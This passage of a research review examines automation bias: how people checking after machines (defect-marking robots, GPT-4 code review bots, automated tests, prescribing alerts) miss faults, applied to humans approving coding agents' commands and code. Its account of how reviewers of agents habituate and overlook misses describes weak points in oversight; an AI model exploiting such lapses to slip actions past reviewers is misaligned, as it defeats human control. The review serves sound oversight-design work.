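The remedy depends on why reviewers miss faults. If they are loafing, holding them individually responsible should help. If they overlook faults because the robot rarely misses any, planted faults should help more. If the robot's marks distract them, showing the marks later may be enough. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested later marks on students who searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained a tumor. The students missed fewer tumors when they searched and answered before seeing the computer's marks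 than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms.

In Kunar's other experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks after answering. They looked at them for only 34% of the images, and they missed 32% of the tumors, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically. A machine check after the person's decision may therefore do little good if the person can skip it.

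### Two people in sequence

Cymek's 2024 experiments, described in the first section, used a person in place of the robot. One experiment was blind. In the other, the second inspector saw scripted marks until the last block. Each of the four blocks contained nine targets, and about a tenth of the images had at least one.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
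| Blind: participants | 20 | 19 | 21 | |
| Blind: share of image searched | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blind: targets found per block, of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks shown: participants | 19 | 19 | 19 | |
| Marks shown: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Marks shown: share of image searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Marks shown: targets found in last block, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
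| Marks shown: false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

In the blind experiment, where neither inspector loafed, the drawback of adding a second inspector was more false alarms, 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for one person.

When the marks were visible, the only reliable difference between second inspectors and people working alone was in false alarms. Second inspectors made about a quarter as many as people working alone and a ninth as many as first inspectors. They seem to have wanted more evidence before adding a mark of their own, as people also do when targets are rare. In reviewing an agent's actions, a false alarm would be refusing a harmless request. A reviewer who hardly ever refuses what the software has passed will look efficient, but reviewers improve safety only if they are willing to refuse.

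Detections clearly fell after the robot but not after the human partner, perhaps because their marks failed in different ways. The robot still marked 19 defects in the last block, so students had no obvious reason to think anything had changed. The human partner's marks stopped altogether, and a careful second inspector could have noticed 80 images in a row without a mark. The area searched suggests that some did, since it held steady or rose slightly in the last block for second inspectors but declined over the session for first inspectors and people working alone. Software that checks an agent's actions is more likely to fail as the robot did, with an occasional miss among many correct verdicts.

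Cymek paired up people afterwards who had not worked together, and counted a target as found if either member had found it. These pairs found almost twice as many targets as people working alone. In the experiment with marks, each pair combined a real first inspector, who found fewer than half of the targets in the last block, with someone who had seen a scripted partner's perfect record. The results measure the benefit of a second search, but not exactly what a real pair would achieve if one inspector saw the other's marks.

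### Sharing the job in a chemical plant

Participants in those experiments only inspected pictures. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) gave 36 people three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. The participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, changed the coolant in two vessels, and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. They had to click open two readings to verify a diagnosis fully, so their clicks were a direct record of their checking.

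Half of the participants believed that a partner was monitoring the same system at the same time, and that only the team's result would count. On average, they fully checked 85 of the 144 diagnoses, while people working alone checked 112. Together, two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not reliably more than one person working alone. The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, so the figures measure how much people checked but not what they would have missed.

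Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the team did no better than one person. Participants who worked with a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so their teams did outperform one person. Planted requests would make similar feedback possible for people who approve an agent's actions.

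In these two studies the partners checked at the same time. In the chemical-plant experiments from the first section, where partners checked in sequence, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. According to Cymek, they put no more effort into the parallel task that was theirs alone. Even so, these sequential teams found more faults than individuals did.

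### When the first checker is unreliable

The second person appears to relax because the first checker is reliable. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people who checked documents for errors as part of a team. According to Cymek's summary, participants spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked the document, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

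Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found something similar among 55 people, most of whom worked or trained in industrial inspection. Non-destructive testing means looking for hidden flaws in a part without damaging it. The participants checked a supposed colleague's report on ultrasound images of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. The report contained 13 errors, including three missed flaws and eight wrong measurements. Bertović told some participants that the colleague had long experience, expecting them to check less carefully, but they did no worse than the others. Only five participants rated the colleague's performance above their own, so the visible mistakes seem to have influenced them more than the colleague's reputation did.

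The checkers corrected many of the errors, but this is not enough to support Bertović's conclusion that they were compensating for a weak partner. The experiment had no group working alone, so the checkers were compared with the faulty report, which even a fairly lazy checker could improve on. They also made as many measurement errors as the report contained.

Moher and colleagues provide a better comparison. Some of their participants saw circles that were right in only 25% of the displays with a T. When the circle was wrong, these people found the T 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who saw no circles. Nobody had told them how reliable the circles were, so they estimated it from experience, and their estimates were too high.

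This creates a problem for a machine-first order with labels. As the software improves, reviewers have better reason to trust it and are likely to become worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Telling them the software is fallible may not help much, since Bertović's participants relied on the record they saw rather than what they had been told.

### People who expect a second check

A human-first order has the opposite risk, that people will take less care because they know another check is coming. There is little sign of this when the other checker is a person. Cymek's first inspectors did at least as well as people working alone in both experiments. In another of Bertović's experiments, 29 people evaluated the ultrasound images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task after them. They performed equally well both times, missing about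 one of the 37 flaws on average. The task may have been too easy to reveal a small loss of effort, and Bertović did not record how people searched.

Kunar cites a less reassuring eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues. People in that study looked at less of an image in their first search when they knew computer marks would follow than when they expected no marks. People may find it easier to rely on software than on a colleague, or less embarrassing to leave work for it. Cymek's first inspectors had a colleague as an audience, unlike a developer who expects only a classifier to check an approval afterwards.

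### A weaker check in a better system

Students in the robot group missed more of the robot's mistakes than students working alone did, but the robot had already found nearly all the other defects. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects. The totals below assume that the robot group left the robot's correct marks in place.

| Who checks | Defects missed, of 96 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 19 |
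| Robot alone | 5 |
| Robot, then person | 1.7 |
| Robot, then a person as careful as those working alone | 0.8 |

The loss of attention raised the number of defects that got through from 0.8 to 1.7, still less than a tenth of what one person missed alone. In the first section's terms, s was 5% and h was 34%, so about 1.8% of defects got past both checks. If h stayed at 34%, the robot could miss almost 59% of the defects before the two checks together did worse than a person working alone.

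A real machine's misses would probably be harder to spot than these five, which the researchers chose and which students working alone usually found. In the worst case, the person would notice none of them, leaving the robot's own five misses, still far fewer than 19. More generally, if software misses fewer dangerous actions than a person would, putting it first cannot make the combination worse than the person alone, however careless the person becomes, as long as the person cannot undo what the software catches. The students could have removed the robot's correct marks but had little reason to, whereas a developer who wants a blocked command to run has a reason to release it.

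## Code review after a machine has reviewed

The students in Berlin were looking for cracks and scratches in pictures. Reviewing an agent's command requires reading text and working out what it will do, which is closer to code review, where programmers read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. In code review, machine checks often come first already. By the time a person reads a change, software may have tested it and a language model may have commented on it.

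### How a change gets approved

A change starts as a pull request from a developer or a coding agent. A continuous integration service builds the program with the change and runs the project's automated tests. If a test fails, the author normally fixes the code before asking anyone to read it. A review bot, now usually a language model, may then comment on particular lines. Finally, a human reviewer reads the code, often with the test results and the bot's comments in view, and approves it, asks for changes, or just comments.

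The home appliance company Beko began using a bot based on GPT-4 in its code reviews in November 2023. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined three projects there. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments on each pull request, while human reviewers had been leaving 0.31. Pull request authors marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, which was meant to show that they had made the suggested change. They made some of these changes before any person had commented.

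Automated tests resemble a filter, but they remove faults rather than whole cases, so the reviewer still sees every change, with fewer faults in it. A bot's comments are labels. Code review is more forgiving than a gate on an irreversible action because the person usually keeps the final decision and the team can revert a bad change.

### Starting from a machine's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether developers review code better when they start from a machine's review. The 29 participants, all but one of them professional developers, completed 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. In one program, for example, the code for hexadecimal numbers used base 8 instead of base 16.

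The developers worked under three conditions, with a different program each time. In one, they had only the code. In another, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, delete or add to. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had GPT-4 reword it, but told the developers that software had produced it.

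| | No machine review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the machine review, average | | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues the developer kept | | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
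| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Developer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, though the averages in the table give 81%. The higher figure is probably an average of the percentages for individual reviews. Developers also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had pointed to. A typical review covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, but the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments overlapped more, so together they covered fewer different lines. Two people assigned to review the same change are therefore more likely to miss the same faults if both have read the same machine review.

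GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. The final reviews based on them contained a median of 50%, no more than the reviews that developers wrote from scratch. If developers had searched as well after reading GPT-4's review as they did without it, and independently of it, the final reviews should have contained about 1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%. Taken at face value, the results mean that developers found only about 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed, so h, the share of the machine's misses that the person misses too, was about 86%. This figure is rough because it mixes a median with an average and depends on developers having kept all of GPT-4's correct points. The issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

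The experiment was also imprecise, with 24 reviews in each condition. Tufano and colleagues' best estimate is that GPT-4's review did not change the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. Doubling the odds would raise a developer's chance of finding an issue from 50% to 67%. The review may therefore have helped somewhat, though probably not as much as an independent second check would.

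Developers who started from the complete list kept all four issues on average and added 5.6 of their own. Developers without a machine review found about 5.7 issues besides the planted ones, assuming they found about half of the four planted issues on average. So a short, correct machine review does not seem to have stopped people from looking further. Developers who received GPT-4's longer review added 4.7 points, but that review had already listed many of the minor issues they might have raised. The machine's comments may have affected where developers looked more than how hard they worked.

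The additional issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, giving an average of 2.2 to the planted issues, 1.8 to the other issues that people found, and 1.6 to GPT-4's other issues. They agreed only moderately, though they rarely gave opposite ratings. GPT-4 suggested that a method with several conditions might benefit from explanatory comments, which received a low rating, but it missed the hexadecimal error.

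Reviews with machine help also took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically reliable. Even a correct comment takes time to read and check against the code.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 42% is weak evidence of how much today's software would find. How developers behaved once they had a machine's review matters more here, and the inspection experiments suggest that a more reliable model could make that behavior worse.

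Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine's review only after the person has finished, but they did not test that order. Students in Kunar's study did find more tumors when they searched before seeing the computer's marks. A developer who reviews first would still have to reconsider the code when the machine's comments arrive, and we can't tell from the experiment how well people do that.

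Earlier comments do not always narrow a review. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli showed existing review comments to some of 85 developers and hid them from the rest. They found that the comments reminded reviewers of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, without making them less likely to find other types of bug. A possible explanation for the difference is that nine points from GPT-4 look like a complete review, while a few comments from a colleague don't. The developers who received only four points from a supposed machine, and then added plenty of their own, would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

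### Comments upfront or on request

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of presenting machine help to reviewers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The assistant summarized one pull request and listed possible problems before the person began, while for the other it responded when asked questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to the finding that highlighted lines can draw reviewers away from other parts of the code.

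Participants generally preferred to have the assistant's review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for help when they already knew the code or wanted to stay in control. One liked the upfront summary but worried about getting "a bit colored" by the suggested improvements and missing something else. This participant proposed that the assistant first explain what the code does, and that the reviewer then look for issues alone before asking the assistant whether there are any more. This would give reviewers the context they wanted without showing them the assistant's suggestions before they had looked for issues themselves.

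Another participant would let the assistant do most of the reviewing on small, low-risk changes. That saves effort where mistakes do little harm, but the reviewer has to recognize a low-risk change before examining it, and `make migrate` would have looked like one. A third participant thought the upfront review would help most with colleagues who skim the code and say it looks good. Such reviewers may catch more faults by following the machine, even uncritically, than by skimming alone.

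The trial recorded what people liked, not how many faults they found. Preference is a poor guide here, since the designs that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's work were also the ones that people liked less. The interviews showed that, with either version, participants sometimes struggled to pick out the important findings in long summaries. In an earlier round of interviews, one developer said that people stop reading automated checks that raise too many false alarms, and then miss the real problems. Reviewers can therefore ignore a machine review as well as rely on it too much.

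### Less discussion after automated tests

Experiments on code review are small and short, but projects keep years of review comments, so researchers can study how review changes when a project adds a machine check. Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis-CI, then the most popular continuous integration service on the site. Developers discussed pull requests less after the automated tests were added, by about one comment per pull request according to *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023). A drop in the number of revisions did not explain the change. Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

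A drop in review comments could be harmless, because pull request authors may already have fixed the faults that tests found. But reviewers might also read less carefully when they see that every test has passed, and the number of comments doesn't show which happened. Suppose a reviewer used to notice two of the four faults in a pull request. If tests now remove two faults before review and the reviewer still notices half of the rest, the number of comments falls from two to one. It also falls to one if the tests remove nothing and the reviewer notices only one of the four faults.

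Comment counts have other weaknesses. Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) discusses a similar fall after projects adopted review bots, and notes that the researchers couldn't see emails or private messages. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that projects that frequently build and test their code receive more review comments than projects that rarely do, but it compared different projects, and busy projects may simply have more builds and more comments. Cassee and colleagues compared the same projects before and after adoption, which gives better evidence about what the tests changed.

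Developers give both kinds of explanation. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) collected 578 remarks about the effect of continuous integration on code review. Automation was the most common theme, with 139 mentions, while 43 remarks cited higher confidence. That confidence is reasonable if the tests cover what could go wrong, but a reviewer who feels it without considering whether they do is showing automation bias.

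Looking at how reviewers treat test code can help tell the explanations apart, because automated tests don't check themselves well. Running a test shows whether the program passes it, but not whether it tests the right thing, and a test that checks nothing always passes. If reviewers read test code less after automation arrives, it is harder to argue that the machine has already dealt with the faults they used to find there.

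Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, compared reviews of test code before and after six large projects adopted GitHub's automation service. In two of them, the data analysis library Pandas and the data processing system Spark, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changed test files immediately after adoption, and in Spark the share kept falling. In three others, comments on test code were so rare that the typical share was at or near zero both before and after.

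Across all six projects combined, Sun and colleagues found no statistically reliable shift in review comments from test code to the rest of the program. They then excluded the code editor VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 review comments concerned test files. In the other five projects, the shift was reliable, and the odds of a comment on ordinary code, relative to test code, rose by about 39%. Excluding VSCode was reasonable, but the researchers did so after analyzing the full set, which weakens the result.

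The fall in review comments in Pandas and Spark is still the best sign here that reviewers relied on automation for work it could not do, but it is not conclusive. Some of the old comments may have been about tests that failed to run, which GitHub's service does catch, and other changes in the two projects could have coincided with adoption. Some projects may also have had automated tests already, since the service was not the first of its kind. Sun and colleagues advise teams not to let test code become "trusted by default" once the automated checks pass.

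Beko's experience with its bot was just as uneven. Human reviewers left an average of 0.31 comments per pull request before the bot arrived and 0.28 afterwards, which is not a reliable difference, but individual projects changed in opposite directions. In one project, human comments doubled from 0.14 to 0.29. In another, they fell from 0.37 to 0.08, and the average pull request closed in about three hours instead of six. Reviewers in that second project may have stopped looking for problems, or the bot may have found them first. A Beko practitioner worried that reviewers would stop looking, and imagined one reasoning that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

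### Growing approval of agents' code

Reviewers can also come to trust the author of a change. A reviewer may see dozens of pull requests from a coding agent in a few months, much as a Claude Code user sees dozens of permission prompts in a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

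Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths, from least to most experienced. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the remaining reviews, people commented without deciding. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. When each person's reviews are split into earlier and later halves instead, the increase in approval is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

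The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, but another possibility is that the agents improved. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the code was getting better, reviewers who approved more of it were doing their job properly.

Yu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this:

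- The typical size of a pull request stayed about the same, so agents were not simply submitting smaller changes.
- Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.
- Approval followed a reviewer's experience with agents more closely than it followed the calendar.

The size of a change is a poor measure of its quality, and the fall in approval for people's code is compatible with better agents. Approval could even have fallen because developers gave agents the easier tasks and kept the harder ones.

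The link with experience is stronger evidence, because an update to an agent reaches experienced and inexperienced reviewers at the same time. But each reviewer gains experience over time, and half of them contributed 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Experience could also improve the code they review, because people who work with an agent for months may learn which tasks it handles well and how to describe them.

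Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments favors habituation, particularly because the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments mostly record the problems a reviewer found, not how much the reviewer inspected. Better code would also lead the same reviewers to approve more and comment less, so the pattern fits either explanation. The study of automated tests has the same ambiguity.

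The timing data are also inconclusive. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that may be time in a queue rather than time spent reviewing.

The study therefore shows that people approved more agent-written code as they gained experience, but not that they became careless. Planting faults of known severity early and late in a reviewer's experience would help to distinguish carelessness from other explanations, such as better agents. For instance, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in their sessions, and better agents cannot explain that drop because Anthropic planted the commands itself. Researchers could also check how many of the approved changes later needed repair.

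### When the label says a model wrote the code

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, avoided the problem that agents keep improving by using only human-written code. They took it from pre-ChatGPT versions of two open-source projects and labeled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictitious model. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how people read it had to come from the label.

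The 32 participants, who worked in software at 20 organizations, reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They spent longer on labeled passages, by about five seconds (a third) on a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage. On very short or simple passages there was little or no difference. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped across the code. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people read the labeled code for longer but just as thoroughly.

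The label did not reduce scrutiny, at least by these measures. It is unknown whether it improved the reviews, because the researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many of them participants found. As the circuit board experiment showed, people can look at a fault without noticing it. Participants may also have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which was part of the label. Fourteen said they used the prompt in their review.

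Participants' accounts of how carefully they reviewed the code did not reliably match how they read it. Many said they reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent more time on it. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code, but they too tended to give the labeled passages some extra attention.

These results are compatible with the rise in approval on GitHub. The laboratory participants had about an hour with an unfamiliar tool, and many already distrusted code from language models. The GitHub reviewers had weeks or months to get used to particular agents. People could start out wary of a model's code and relax as it proves reliable or as they tire of checking it, and a single session would capture only the initial wariness.

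The wording of the label also matters for the order of checks, because a reviewer has reason to be suspicious of code labeled as written by a model, but reason to relax if it is labeled as already checked by software. Khojah and colleagues tested only the first kind of label and provided no automated tests with the files, but their interviews suggest how passing tests might affect a review. One engineer described glancing at labeled code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depending on the test cases. Another developer thought that tests usually catch the mistakes people make, but that a model's code can pass them and still be logically wrong. If that is right, the engineer would be relying on tests to catch the mistakes that tests are most likely to miss.

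## Drug alerts in electronic prescribing

Prescribing software checks each drug order a hospital doctor makes and usually raises no alert. The doctor then knows only that the software found nothing wrong, like a code reviewer who sees that every test has passed. Some hospitals have also cut the number of alerts, hoping that doctors would pay more attention to the rest. The main argument for filtering what a person reviews is likewise that people pay more attention when they have less to review.

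### From the order to the pharmacist

A doctor chooses a drug and a dose on screen. The software checks the order against the patient's allergies, the patient's other medicines and the usual dose range. If it finds a problem, it may interrupt the doctor with an alert. The doctor can accept the alert and withdraw the order, or override the alert, sometimes after giving a reason. A pharmacist verifies the order before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. More medication errors occur during prescribing than at any later stage, according to *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*.

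The software backs up the doctor by checking a drug the doctor has already chosen. But the doctor knows this check is coming and can still change the prescription afterwards, so it is easy to leave the search for drug interactions to the software. The pharmacist reviews the prescription after the software has checked it, so for the pharmacist the sequence is machine-first.

In the hospital data reported in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, physicians placed about 176,612 orders and the software raised 11,350 "red" alerts, which require a response. That is 6.4 alerts per hundred orders, so at least 93% of orders went on to a pharmacist without a red alert.

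A doctor who sees no alert can't tell from the screen whether the order is safe, the software doesn't cover the problem, the software has malfunctioned, or the hospital has switched off that kind of alert.

### When no alert appears

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested how people respond to wrong alerts and to missing ones in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. On a simulated system, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees each prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight drugs. One order on every list was dangerous for that patient, and a pharmacist rated most of these errors as serious and one as potentially lethal. The students had to prescribe everything except the drugs they thought were wrong.

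For three patients, the software was off, and the students knew it. For another three, it flagged only the dangerous order. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous order and falsely flagged a safe drug. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and had instructed them to always double-check the alerts in a drug reference built into the system.

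A second analysis of the same sessions, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used the system's log to see how often students did so. It excluded the one-third of scenarios in which the researchers had interrupted the students. The table combines the two analyses.

| | Software off | Correct alert | Danger missed, false alert on a safe drug |
|---|---|---|---|
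| Missed the dangerous order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Looked up the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Looked up the safe drug with the false alert | | | 48.9% |
| Share of task time spent in the drug reference | 34.0% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

Without software, students missed about half of the dangerous orders. With a correct alert, they missed one in twelve, but when the software failed to flag the danger, more than three quarters of the students missed it too. They also followed most of the false alerts, leaving out a drug that the patient needed.

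Judging by the log, this was probably because the students took the lack of an alert to mean that a drug was safe, even though they had been told to double-check. Nearly half looked up a drug in the reference when it had an alert, whether the alert was right or wrong, but only 15% looked up the dangerous drug when it had none.

Looking a drug up did not always help. Among students who opened the page that described the danger, 46% missed it when the software was on but raised no alert, compared with 35% when the software was off. Some inspectors in Berlin similarly uncovered a defect without noticing it. Students who didn't open the page caught 42% of the dangerous orders with the software off, presumably from what they already knew, but only 17% when it was on and raised no alert. Students chose what to look up, so these groups aren't strictly comparable. But an earlier analysis of the experiment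 found that students who missed errors were under less mental load than those who caught them, which also suggests that they were thinking less about the order.

Time was again a misleading measure. Students who used the reference spent a larger share of their time on it when the software was wrong than when it was right, probably because they were reading about the safe drug that had triggered a false alert.

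Whenever the software missed a danger, it also raised a false alert for the same patient. Every patient had exactly one dangerous order, so a student who had noticed this pattern might have removed the wrongly flagged drug and stopped looking. The 78% therefore reflects both failures, and a missing alert alone might have done less harm.

Students missed 79% of dangers that triggered no alert, whether or not they were interrupted, and the length of the drug list made no difference either. This is some evidence against the idea that busy reviewers rely more on the software, though the interruption was brief and the half-finished order was still on screen afterwards. The students were also inexperienced, and no real patients were at risk. Every list contained a dangerous order, so students saw them far more often than a doctor would, and the low-prevalence effect could not have added to the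 misses.

### How good the software has to be

The experiment allows a rough calculation of when such software is worth having. If it raises an alert for a share c of dangerous orders, and people respond as these students did, the share of dangerous orders that get through is

c × 8.3% + (1 − c) × 77.8%.

Students working on their own missed 49.1% of the dangers. People using the software would miss a smaller share if it caught more than 41% of the dangers. Even if they missed every danger that the software missed, it would need to catch only 56%. The circuit-board results suggested the same conclusion.

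The calculation leaves out false alerts, which do harm when people obey them. It also depends on people accepting the correct alerts. The students overrode only 8.3% of those. The reason they gave was often the condition the drug was meant to treat, such as vomiting, and that doesn't address the danger. Working doctors override alerts far more often.

### What an override means

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies. Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. In the 2023 records analyzed in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts,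 including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

Overriding an alert is like releasing a command that a classifier has blocked, so these figures suggest that users of coding agents may also release blocked commands nearly every time. The figures don't show whether doctors who override alerts are careless, because most drug alerts don't call for any action. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others involved interactions that doctors were already managing or that didn't matter for that patient. If the same proportion held when doctors place orders, a doctor who never made a mistake would override ten alerts in eleven, or 91%.

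The share of overrides that were wrong would be a more useful number, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates from 3.2% to over 90%. So wide a range mostly reflects differences in how researchers and hospitals define a wrong override.

Hospital staff and researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which people dismiss all alerts because they get too many, or too many irrelevant ones. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a way to measure it in only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, which would distinguish a tired doctor from one who is right to ignore a bad alert. They also suggest that fatigue is a more likely explanation when people override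 all kinds of alert about equally often. The allergy figures fit that pattern, but they would look the same if the software were equally poor at recognizing dangerous and harmless allergies.

### Repeated alerts and busy clinicians

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to distinguish between two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded with information, much of it useless, or they might have become used to alerts they see often. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. They received about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

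Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% relative drop for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

Ancker and colleagues found little evidence of habituation. They followed six new reminders from the month they appeared, and only one, about flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a decline. Patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, so that decline may not have been caused by falling attention. Six reminders is a small sample, and monthly averages can't show whether attention falls within a day, as it seemed to within a session for Anthropic's testers.

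The findings are also weaker for drug alerts than for reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the rate could hardly fall further. The links between acceptance and the volume and repetition of alerts were not statistically reliable once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Because the study compared clinicians with each other, it can't show that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians with sicker patients receive more reminders and may have better reasons to put them off.

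Removing repeated alerts is still promising. About a third of drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. When clinicians had overridden the first alert, they overrode later ones 99.9% of the time. A doctor who has already considered an interaction and accepted the risk learns nothing from seeing the alert again. A coding agent that repeatedly asks for approval of the same harmless command creates the same problem, although the same command can have a different effect later if, for example, somebody has edited the Makefile.

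### Whether fewer alerts get more attention

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept only the severe ones. The hospital hoped doctors would accept more of the remaining interaction alerts and more alerts of other kinds. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

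The share of orders that raised any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Knight and colleagues studied how doctors responded to each kind of alert by looking at orders that had raised only one.

| Kind of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

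Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled after filtering, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the whole rise could have come from removing the alerts that doctors ignored most, with no change in how they treated the rest. The alerts that remained were the severe ones, which doctors may have accepted more often all along. Suppose there were also 4,461 severe alerts before the change, and doctors accepted 3.9% of them. The other 14,756 alerts would then have needed an acceptance rate of only 1.5% to produce the old average of 2.1%.

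The other two rows are a better test of attention because the hospital didn't change the rules for duplicate and allergy alerts. If a lighter load had made doctors more attentive, they should have accepted more of both. They accepted duplicate alerts exactly as often as before and allergy alerts slightly less often. The test is imperfect because some of these alerts had previously appeared together with an intermediate interaction alert, so they joined the single-alert group only after the change. The drop from 25.6% to 16.0% may also be too small for doctors to notice. Still, there is no sign here that doctors shifted their attention from the alerts the hospital removed to those it kept.

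Other before-and-after studies have the same problem. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts, but removing those alerts would lower the average rate even if pharmacists treated the remaining ones as before. Knight and colleagues cite two studies in which acceptance of alerts did not change.

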